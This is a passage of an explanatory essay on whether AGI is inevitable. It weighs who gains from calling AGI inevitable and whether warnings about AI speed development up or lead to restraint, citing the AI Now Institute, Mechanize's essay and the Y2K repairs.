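Researchers could test the psychological part of the mechanism directly and cheaply by telling one group that AGI is certain, a second that it is very likely and a third that it depends on what governments do, then asking all three whether they support a ban. Until somebody does this, that part of the mechanism is a plausible guess based on studies of elections, fees and traffic laws.

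### Who gains from the claim

The AI Now Institute accuses the AI industry of self-interest, arguing that talk of AGI gives the industry's plans a "veneer of inevitability", keeps investors paying for ever larger models and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm that present systems cause. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of the language of AI executives, adds that they often pair inevitability with a promise of universal prosperity. Together the two claims justify huge investment and make calls for caution sound like opposition to progress.

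This charge is easy to make against Mechanize because Barnett and colleagues end their essay with a hiring notice, which makes any reader they persuade a possible recruit. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that their case for wanting automation sounds like "misleading PR". Separately, he objected that humanity coordinates badly today but could get better at it, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose its way through the tech tree.

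A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it, and Barnett and colleagues offer historical evidence that anyone can check. Their critics have interests too, since Drago also runs an AI company.

A speaker's vested interest in a claim affects how much we learn from the fact that they make it. Suppose that company heads would call AGI inevitable with a probability of 90% if it were inevitable and 80% if it were not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI is inevitable should then raise that to only about 53% after hearing them say so. Their arguments could still justify a much larger change, but readers have to judge those arguments for themselves.

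### Warnings can hurry people or stop them

People who fear AI also speak of it as unstoppable. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds the same assumption among those who warn of human extinction, those who want to go faster and some critics of the industry. It leads the first group to want centralised control, the second to reject regulation and the third to regard reform as futile. The AI Now Institute says that people with existential fears have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along, because they make AI sound all-powerful and encourage the idea of an arms race with China.

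This argument has some merit. When OpenAI started in 2015, its founders wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous good or harm, and they set out to build it. But the AI Now Institute's comparison is hard to test, since nobody knows how fast companies would have moved without the warnings. Fear has also led to restraint, including the call for a pause in 2023 and Anthropic's decision in 2026 to delay training a model.

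A warning can prevent the harm it describes. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000, because their software stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent huge sums on repairs, and little went wrong. Warnings about AI could likewise lead people to organise before they lose their jobs or their influence. But Jedlička acknowledges that the early revolts against machines often had only short-lived effects.

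Whether fear leads to haste or restraint probably depends on what people think they can do about the danger. The programmers of the 1990s knew they could fix the fault and had a fixed deadline. A government that thinks nobody can stop dangerous AI is more likely to hurry than one that thinks its rivals would accept a halt.
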